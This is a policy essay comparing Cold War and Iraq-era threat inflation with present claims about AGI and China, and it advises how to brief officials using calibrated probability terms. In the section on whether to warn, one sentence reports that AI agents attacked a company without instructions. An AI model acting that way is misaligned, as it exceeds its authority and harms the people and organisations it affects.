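An analyst can guard against this by writing down a rule for selecting cases before looking at how they ended. A useful rule for AGI would include cases where people claimed that a technology would soon shift power towards a rival, some of them stood to gain from being believed, and officials or people close to them discussed attacking before the shift happened. Cases that meet these conditions should be included even if the warning was wrong or nobody attacked.

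It leaves out Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which alarmed Washington in the early 1980s and helped persuade the Pentagon to fund its own AI programme. Nobody proposed bombing Japan, so we can learn about urgency from this case but not about preventive force.

Choosing only scares that succeeded is another mistake. In *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, Cavanaugh (2007) compares early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the invasion of Iraq to explain how threat inflation succeeds. Such cases can't show why it succeeded unless they are compared with cases where it failed.

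The early Cold War debate about preventive war, the bomber and missile gaps, and the invasion of Iraq all meet the rule, though the gaps meet the third condition only weakly. So do Israel's strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, American deliberations about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. With so few cases, a comparison can suggest which conditions matter but can't be used to estimate odds.

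### Preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War* (Silverstone, 2003) finds that officers, academics and senior officials made similar proposals until the mid-1950s.

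Air Force officers had a professional reason to like preventive war. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that they believed no defence could stop every bomber, so the best protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft before they took off. General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy who built a force meant to destroy America had already committed an act of war, so striking first was a form of defence. This reasoning also made the Air Force the most important armed service.

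For most of the American nuclear monopoly, President Truman could not have carried out a decisive attack. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in July 1947. During the Berlin blockade a year later, its war plan called for 100 or more, but it had only about 50 bombs and 32 aircraft able to deliver them. The 1949 Harmon report, as described by Gentile, estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

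By the summer of 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs, and the outbreak of the Korean War had revived the argument for preventive war. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that America should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". According to Time's *Background For War*, Anderson said that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force chief of staff relieved Anderson of his post, and Truman called preventive wars the "weapons of dictators".

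Truman rejected preventive war even though his advisers thought the danger was serious. NSC-68, the strategy paper they finished that April, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and might then be able to win with a surprise attack. It still rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find such a war repugnant. The stockpile prediction was fairly accurate, since later estimates put the 1954 total at about 150.

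President Eisenhower was more willing to consider preventive war. In 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force America to consider whether its "duty to future generations" was to start a war at the best moment. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the country should prepare to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had always raised the question seriously. Seven weeks later a reporter asked him about preventive war. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) called it "an impossibility today" and said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

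The news conference was a poor guide to what the president was discussing in private, and the council's minutes alone could have led a reader to expect a war that never came. A draft policy paper that December rejected preventive war, and Eisenhower approved the final policy in January 1955. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that fear of losing the nuclear advantage strongly influenced American policy in these years, and that senior officials took aggressive options seriously.

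Silverstone attributes Truman's refusal to attack the Soviet Union in 1950 largely to moral objections, and Eisenhower's later refusal to practical ones. By 1954 an American attack could not have prevented a Soviet reply that would kill millions, Eisenhower did not know what anyone would do with the world after winning, and Congress could hardly debate a surprise attack in secret. The contrast between them is less sharp than Silverstone suggests. When a reporter asked whether his objections were only military, Eisenhower answered that there were also moral and political reasons, but that the idea was too unthinkable to need them. It was also easier for Truman to refuse on principle while he had too few bombs.

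The public also distinguished between expecting a war and wanting to start one. In October 1954, 64% of Americans told Gallup that a major war with the Soviet Union was bound to come sooner or later. Two months earlier, only 13% had agreed with going to war while America still had the nuclear advantage.

### The bomber and missile gaps, 1955–1961

Air-power advocates wanted more aircraft well before they had evidence of a bomber gap. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, reports that in January 1948 a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable.

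The evidence came from a Soviet air show in July 1955, where about ten Bison heavy bombers flew past in different formations and observers thought they had seen at least 20. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that analysts then allowed for aircraft not fit to fly, which implied a fleet of up to 40. The estimate was up to about four times the number on display before anyone had tried to forecast production.

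Air Force experts predicted 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1961, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, but by 1957 the forecast had shrunk to about 200. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes had photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bison bombers. *Metz, France*, a web page that recounts the flights, says the photographs allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. The CIA gave out lower production figures that November but could not reveal their source, so Congress was not reassured and the controversy continued.

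The missile gap scare followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. An August 1958 intelligence estimate said that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) credits the next round of estimates, scheduled for late 1959, with a realistic date for the first deployment. Those estimates were much less accurate about numbers. One predicted 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range. Within months, a group of analysts from the armed services and intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational site.

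| What Americans feared | Forecast | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bombs, mid-1954 | 200 | About 150 |
| Soviet heavy bombers, 1961 | 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | Probably fewer than 10 |
| An Iraqi nuclear weapon | Within a year of obtaining fissile material abroad, otherwise 2007 to 2009 | No active programme |

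In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) describes the new estimate as "on firmer ground than any previous estimate".

Many of the people who gave the warnings had something to gain. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, which Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years. H. Rowan Gaither also chaired the board of RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA's estimates of Soviet missiles were too low. Symington took the complaint to Eisenhower. Symington and John F. Kennedy,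 who also warned of a missile gap, ran for president in 1960.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a talking paper from 1968, says that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA was defending its reputation, but Eisenhower's behaviour supports the claim, because he had seen the estimates and did not panic.

The missile-gap scare led to more weapons but no attack. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Council Report* from those years says that preventive war "is not an acceptable course" for the United States or its major allies. Kennedy's administration learned soon after taking office that the gap did not exist, but still settled on a force of 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines.

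Correcting the estimate also made a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces look more feasible, because those forces now seemed so few. In September 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small attack of this kind. He meant it as an option if fighting began, and Kennedy never used it. Still, learning that a rival is weak can make an attack more tempting, which fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that the leading state is more likely to attack.

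### Iraq, 2003

President George W. Bush's administration called its policy "preemption", but supporters of the war acknowledged they had no evidence of an impending Iraqi attack. They feared what Iraq might do once it had nuclear weapons, or that it might give chemical or biological weapons to terrorists.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it obtained enough fissile material abroad, but probably not before 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that the evidence showed a full nuclear weapons programme. In a speech that month, President Bush said Iraq could have a weapon in less than a year if it produced, bought or stole enough enriched uranium, but he did not mention the longer timeline. He argued that uncertainty about Iraq's progress was no reason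 to wait, because "we have every reason to assume the worst".

In Congress, 77% of senators and 69% of representatives voted to authorise the use of force against Iraq. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that George W. Bush's senior officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from early 2001 and chose the intelligence that helped their case. A special intelligence estimate in October 2002 found that Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction unprovoked. Officials nevertheless portrayed him as impossible to deter, without explaining why the threat of American retaliation would fail. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security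 adviser, had written that any such Iraqi weapons would be "unusable", because using them would lead to Iraq's destruction.

Kenneth Pollack, an outside expert, helped persuade people who distrusted Bush. His book *The Threatening Storm* called Hussein exceptionally reckless, and at least ten members of Congress cited him when they explained their support for war. Three years earlier, he had argued in a co-written article that there was no better alternative to containing Iraq.

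Kaufmann goes too far in saying that the administration's errors did not come from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The agencies overestimated the threat, and officials then exaggerated it further. Officials also promised that the occupation would be short and cheap, a claim hardly anyone in the debate challenged. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis.

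### When threat inflation succeeds

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on the subject, measure it against disinterested analysis. An exaggerated danger may still be real. Freedman's *War in Iraq* (2004) describes a long tradition of leaders overstating threats because they wanted the public to accept sacrifices, and gives an example from 1947, when the rivalry with the Soviet Union was real.

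Kaufmann lists four signs of threat inflation, any one of which is enough:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible
- worst-case assertions on several questions that have little to do with one another
- a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence
- circular reasoning, such as inferring weapons from hostile intentions and hostile intentions from the weapons

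The first sign is little help with AGI, because experts' forecasts span several decades and almost any date falls within that range. The second is more useful. A speaker deserves suspicion for giving the most frightening answer to four largely separate questions: whether AGI is near, whether China is close to it, whether it would be decisive, and whether the lead would last. An analyst should also watch for anyone who treats a Chinese laboratory's secrecy as evidence of an AGI project, then cites the project as proof that China has something to hide.

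Kaufmann argues that five things helped the Bush administration succeed. It changed the question from containing a regional aggressor to preventing a terrorist attack on America. It controlled what intelligence the public saw. The president had more credibility on foreign policy than his critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to check him. Finally, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left the country in a mood of crisis. All but the last are built into the American political system, so Kaufmann thinks that similar failures could happen again.

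Ronald Krebs disputes part of this account in Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), *Selling the Market Short*. In a 2007 article with Jennifer Lobasz, he argued that how Bush described the 2001 attacks had left leading Democrats with no acceptable grounds for opposing the war. On this view, better information alone would not have stopped it.

The missile gap shows that the effect of an exaggerated threat depends on who is exaggerating it. Eisenhower, who controlled the intelligence and had a general's authority, was the main sceptic. The Air Force, contractors and ambitious senators could create pressure for more missiles without him, but they could not order an attack. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains why such groups often win arguments about spending. The benefits of a military programme go to a few organisations, which work hard to promote it, while the costs are spread over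 everyone else.

AI companies are in a similar position to those groups, since they can lobby for data centres and contracts but have no authority to use force. A president who adopted their claims would have all the advantages Kaufmann describes.

### What separates Iraq from the Soviet cases

| | Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Bomber and missile gaps | Iraq, 2003 | AGI claims about China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
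| Expected cost of war | High, then catastrophic | Catastrophic | Low, according to the administration | Catastrophic, though sabotage could look cheap |
| Strength of the target | Large army, later nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Weak army, no nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| Main source of the warning | Military officers and some officials | Air Force, contractors, senators | The president and his officials | AI companies and forecasters |
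| Leaders' prior wishes | Containment | Restrained defence spending | Removing Saddam Hussein | Winning the AI race while trading with China |
| Quality of intelligence | Late on the first bomb, fairly good on later numbers | Poor before aerial and satellite photographs | Poor, and used selectively | Good on American models, poor on Chinese intentions |
| Result | Build-up, no attack | Build-up, no attack | Preventive war | Undecided |

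Whether the United States attacked did not depend on how accurate the forecast was. Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, although NSC-68 was roughly right about a real and growing danger, and Bush invaded Iraq after warnings about its weapons that turned out to be wrong. Proof that AGI is near would therefore not make preventive war likely, and war would still be possible if the claim were shown to be hype.

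Iraq differed from the Soviet Union in two main ways: it was much weaker, and American leaders already wanted to overthrow its government. The three cases can't show which difference mattered more. The strikes on Iraq's reactor in 1981 and on Iran in 2025 also hit countries without nuclear weapons. But the United States left China's nuclear programme alone before China's first test in 1964, so weakness alone does not lead to an attack.

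### What carries over to AGI, and what does not

Because China has nuclear weapons, the Soviet cases are the better guide to the likelihood of a military strike. They suggest that frightened officials would mostly spend more on American AI, as they did on bombers and missiles, and might keep spending after the fear faded. They also suggest that officials' public denials can differ widely from their private discussions without leading to war.

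These cases are a poorer guide to sabotage. Eisenhower objected that a preventive war would leave cities in ruins, which does not apply to a hacker who spoils a training run. Neither he nor Truman had such an easy and deniable way to slow a nuclear programme. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, but this is therefore only weak evidence that it would leave Chinese laboratories alone.

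Photographs eventually settled the arguments over bombers and missiles. Because AI capabilities are much harder to count, a false alarm about Chinese AGI might last longer than the missile gap scare did.

The role of private companies has no close precedent. Convair stood to gain from fear of Soviet missiles, but it built weapons to government order, and the government knew at least as much about them as anyone. AI companies develop the technology largely on their own initiative, and officials often learn from them what it can do. The nearest parallel may be the atomic scientists, though they did not own the bomb or sell it. Leo Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to start work on the bomb and, according to Silverstone's sources, was among the first civilians to advocate preventive war to keep the American nuclear monopoly.

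This arrangement gives officials one advantage that Eisenhower lacked. Government experts can test an American model, as they did with Mythos, whereas he could not test a Soviet missile. Officials learn much less about China from such a test, and a company may know little more about China than the government does.

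## Briefing officials on an AGI claim

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic described a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. RAND had found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will be decisive. Convincing a president that AGI will be decisive may therefore make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet leaves the president unprepared. Clark did not think the case for telling leaders was "ironclad", though he expected most people to say immediately that they should be told. In his view, the risk of conflict over AI ultimately depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

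Clark adopts RAND's proposal to spread out and harden data centres so that attacks on them achieve less. That would help whatever leaders believed, but hardening American data centres only makes a Chinese attack less tempting. An American adviser would still have to worry about American leaders being tempted to attack China, and Burdette and Demelash think the leading state is more likely to attack.

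### Whether to warn at all

People who favour full warning fear that the government will act only after a disaster. The Oman Observer's August 2026 commentary *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a weekly council where technical leaders from the AI laboratories and senior intelligence officials would review incidents and near misses. The council would force decisions "before the picture is complete". CNAS argued more mildly in December 2025 that uncertainty about AGI does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions.

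The case for reticence is older. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe AI systems, rather than that it would fall behind. On this view, a warning about a rival's progress can do more harm than the progress itself. The article also told readers not to fear a robot uprising. That advice is less reassuring now that AI agents have attacked a company without instructions.

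Officials will hear about AGI even if a briefer says nothing, and they will then have only what they read on their phones. When Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, his post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a count cited by Fortune.

Intelligence analysts who held back would also break their own standards, which forbid them to shape an assessment to suit a policy or to avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong. An analyst who played down AGI to prevent a war would be shaping an assessment to suit a policy, however good the motive. Clark himself favours speaking openly. He had told Congress that June how short he thought the timeline was, and he wrote in the same newsletter that describes the trap that "people should say what they think".

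An adviser can warn officials and still limit the risk of an attack by separating what is known from what people have inferred. For example, a briefing could state as fact that an AI helped to prove a famous theorem, then list the further assumptions needed to conclude that the country with the best AI will dominate the others. A president who can see those assumptions is less likely to act as if all of them were true.

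### How a warning sounds to a busy official

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagined such a briefing from the official's point of view. The official has already spent the morning worrying about a land war in Europe, inflation and seventeen groups that are planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says "something akin to god is coming in two years". Some other experts say AI is mostly nonsense, while others say it matters enormously and the government should leave it alone.

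Every response has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry, and a new institute takes staff or money from something else. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that know far more about the technology, and legislation uses up political favours. If the official manages all of this, the young person says these were the minimum steps needed to gain time.

Clark called this kind of policy work "eschatological", meaning concerned with the end of the world. He sympathised with both people in the story. But his essay shows why a briefing that ends with "you have to do something" is likely to fail. The hardest part is working out what to do, and such a briefing leaves that to the person with the least time. A useful briefing is short and sets out the drawbacks and benefits of each option.

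### The standard terms

American intelligence agencies have rules for expressing uncertainty, partly because of their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence University lists it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in 2004, that evaluators check how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. A directive followed in 2007, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replaced with *Analytic Standards* (2015), known to analysts as ICD 203. It gives analysts two sets of terms for seven levels of likelihood.

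| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ICD 203 scale does not include "will". In a CIA survey of analysts and policy officials, both groups most often read "will" as 100%, while analysts most often read "may" as 50%, so an editor who changes "may" to "will" doubles the probability for many readers. Both groups most often read "unlikely" as 20%, the bottom of its ICD 203 band, so an analyst who uses it to mean 40% could easily mislead them. Printing the percentages beside the words prevents this.

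People also interpret phrases about time differently. In the same survey, 19% of respondents thought "next few years" meant two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. A briefing on AGI should therefore give an end date.

ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and doesn't allow analysts to state both in one sentence. "We have high confidence that AGI is unlikely" leaves readers unsure how worried to be. It is clearer to write that AGI by the end of 2028 is unlikely (20–45%), then explain in a new sentence that confidence is low because forecasters disagree about definitions.

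### From the claim to the page

A briefer can prepare an assessment of almost any AGI claim in eight steps:

1. Quote the claim exactly.
2. Date the claim and the evidence behind it.
3. Separate what the AI could do from what that would mean for the balance of power.
4. Give each part a probability in the standard terms.
5. Say what the speaker stands to gain.
6. Give the best contrary view.
7. List options that make sense even if the claim is wrong.
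8. Name the observations that would change the estimate.

ICD 203 already calls for most of this, including sources' motives, alternative explanations and indicators to watch. Intelligence analysts do not usually recommend policy, so the official's own staff may have to write the list of options.

Wang's post of 22 November 2026 begins "Superintelligence is arriving", but the published extracts give no date. He comes closest to a deadline when he says that how humanity acts "over the next year" will have great consequence. The headline of ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) changed this to choices that "will decide humanity's future".

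Wang was more certain about some predictions than others. He wrote that models will "clearly" have the intelligence to automate AI research, and that AI is "likely" to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. TheWrap quotes him as writing that nearly every field "could be accelerated" beyond what people can understand or monitor. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable".

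Wang was reacting to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check each logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Common Dreams was therefore already out of date when it described the proof as unverified in its report on Wang's post.

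Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This makes using software to check other software less circular than it may sound. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks at the University of Waterloo covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. His attempt at a readable version still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

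Wang reasons that AI will be able to automate AI research because it is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a model can check its reasoning with a proof checker, while testing an idea for a better AI may need a long and costly training run. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. Alpöge also steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, so the proof does not show that AI can direct research alone.

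Wang says even less about the balance of power. Raj quotes him as expecting AI to accelerate "weapons research", but none of the published extracts mentions China or a national lead, so the briefing would need another source for anything it says about China.

**The speaker's interests.** Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, mainly because of AI. It had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's previous company, and Mark Zuckerberg had promised investors a big year for "personal superintelligence". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promotes the same goal to the public. A forecast that superintelligence is near helps justify this spending. Wang's fear of losing control is less useful for promoting Meta's plans, so it deserves somewhat more weight, although he used it in a follow-up post to praise Meta's safety record.

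The best skeptics to cite in a briefing are those who give reasons. A physicist quoted by Common Dreams said flatly that there was no risk of superintelligence coming, which gives an official nothing to check. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is much more useful. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three *AI 2027* authors set out their differences. The three expect progress to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement year by year. The pace of AI research is therefore worth watching.

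*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (ThinkTankWeekly, 2026) summarises a RAND review that found many forecasts cluster in the 2030s and forecasting methods remain immature. The end of 2027 looks very early for superintelligence, which is a higher bar than AGI, but recent progress is a reason not to choose the lowest probability band. The estimates below are judgements based on public evidence, and an agency with better information might choose others.

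### The assessment

> **Meta executive's claim that superintelligence is arriving**
> 3 December 2026
>
> Superintelligence is very unlikely (5–20%) to exist by the end of 2027, but AI is improving fast enough to justify preparing now. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" in response to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found by a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI. Independent software checks found the proof correct. Wang infers that AI will be able to automate AI research, which is less certain because research needs experiments as well as reasoning. Published extracts of his statement give no date and do not mention China. Public comparisons put the best American models three to seven months ahead of open Chinese ones. If one country did build superintelligence by the end of 2027, it is unlikely (20–45%) that it would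 gain a decisive military advantage within a year. Confidence in both estimates is low because forecasts differ by decades and China may have models it has not released. Meta is investing heavily in superintelligence and gains if investors expect it soon. Sceptics argue that even very capable AI would take years to change armed forces and economies. Better federal testing, incident reports from developers and a contingency plan would be useful against today's AI, but would take money and staff from other work. The estimate for superintelligence should rise if outside evaluators confirm that an AI has improved a leading model without people choosing the experiments. It should fall if new models keep improving at mathematics but not at work that software cannot check.

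The options draw on CNAS (2025), which recommended contingency plans, a better flow of information from developers, and more money for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Frelinger and Mueller similarly favour measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

A hurried staff member could turn the same material into this:

> Meta's AI chief has confirmed that superintelligence will arrive within a year. It will accelerate weapons research beyond anything humans can understand or monitor. The United States is dominant in AI, but China is only months behind, and whoever is first will control the balance of power. We have high confidence that this is likely. Decisions about China's programme cannot wait.

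"Confirmed" presents an opinion as a fact. Wang's "could" has become "will", and his remark about the next year has become an arrival date. The United States led by a few months in public comparisons but is now described as "dominant", as if a better model already let it impose its will on China. Wang's fear that people would lose control of AI is a reason for restraint in American laboratories, but the last sentence makes the official feel pressure to act against Chinese ones.

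The two versions could lead to very different decisions. Multiplying the careful version's two estimates gives a 1% to 9% chance that some country builds superintelligence by the end of 2027 and gains a decisive advantage from it within a year. Even if that country were certain to be China, this is well below the 26% needed to justify an attack in the earlier made-up example of two states. The bad version presents the whole sequence as certain, so an official who accepted it and thought China had a one-in-three chance of being first would put the risk at about 33%, which is above the threshold.

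### Planning for the worst case

Officials also have to prepare for outcomes they think unlikely. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how the attacks of 11 September, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset three presidents' plans. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but had mostly failed to plan for the worst results. Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to be ready for AI crises that could come this decade, or even during the current presidential term.

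Chorev and Predd's title is more alarming than their advice. They say nobody can know how AI will develop, and they want officials to compare strategies with "humility and caution". In 2002, President Bush also spoke of assuming the worst, but he was arguing for action against Iraq, while they are arguing for preparation.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that a strategy should protect two things humanity needs to benefit from AI: a way of living with it that leaves people real control over their future, and enough stability between rival powers to make building that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights its argument that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which their "capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

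A planner needs both kinds of advice. Someone who only assumed the worst might prepare to sabotage a Chinese AGI project to avoid losing the race. The common-ground paper gives a reason to object, since such preparations could destroy the stability that both countries need. But its two goals are too broad to guide an official at the start of a crisis. The shared interest that Yuan highlights can also lead to conflict, because a government that thinks it is about to lose control of its future has a motive to attack.

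Worst-case planning is prudent when the precaution costs little compared with the loss it might prevent and does little harm if the danger never appears. Suppose backup systems cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. They are worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1%. If sabotage would prevent the same loss but carried an expected loss of 30 from retaliation, it would make sense only above 30%. An official can therefore justify buying the backups without deciding whether AGI is near, but cannot justify sabotage without deciding that. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments "no regret" if they help whether or not a new risk appears, though even these use up money and staff.

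Sabotage also has a worst case, a war between nuclear powers, so a planner who assumes the worst about a Chinese AGI and the best about an attack on it is not being cautious. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may consider. That rule would count against both a reckless race and a strike that could start a nuclear war. But it needs a minimum probability below which a risk doesn't rule out a strategy, because almost every strategy for advanced AI carries a small risk of catastrophe.

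People are treating a worst case as a forecast once they stop attaching a probability to it. Officials may cite the date from a planning scenario in a budget request as the year they expect AGI, or staff may stop planning for anything else. Some journalists likewise treated Stokes's assumption that AGI was imminent as a forecast. ICD 203 directs analysts to state their important assumptions and explain what would change if they were wrong. If a plan starts with China building superintelligence in 2027, its writers should say on the first page that this is an assumption, how likely they think it is, and which parts of the plan would still be worth funding if it never happened.
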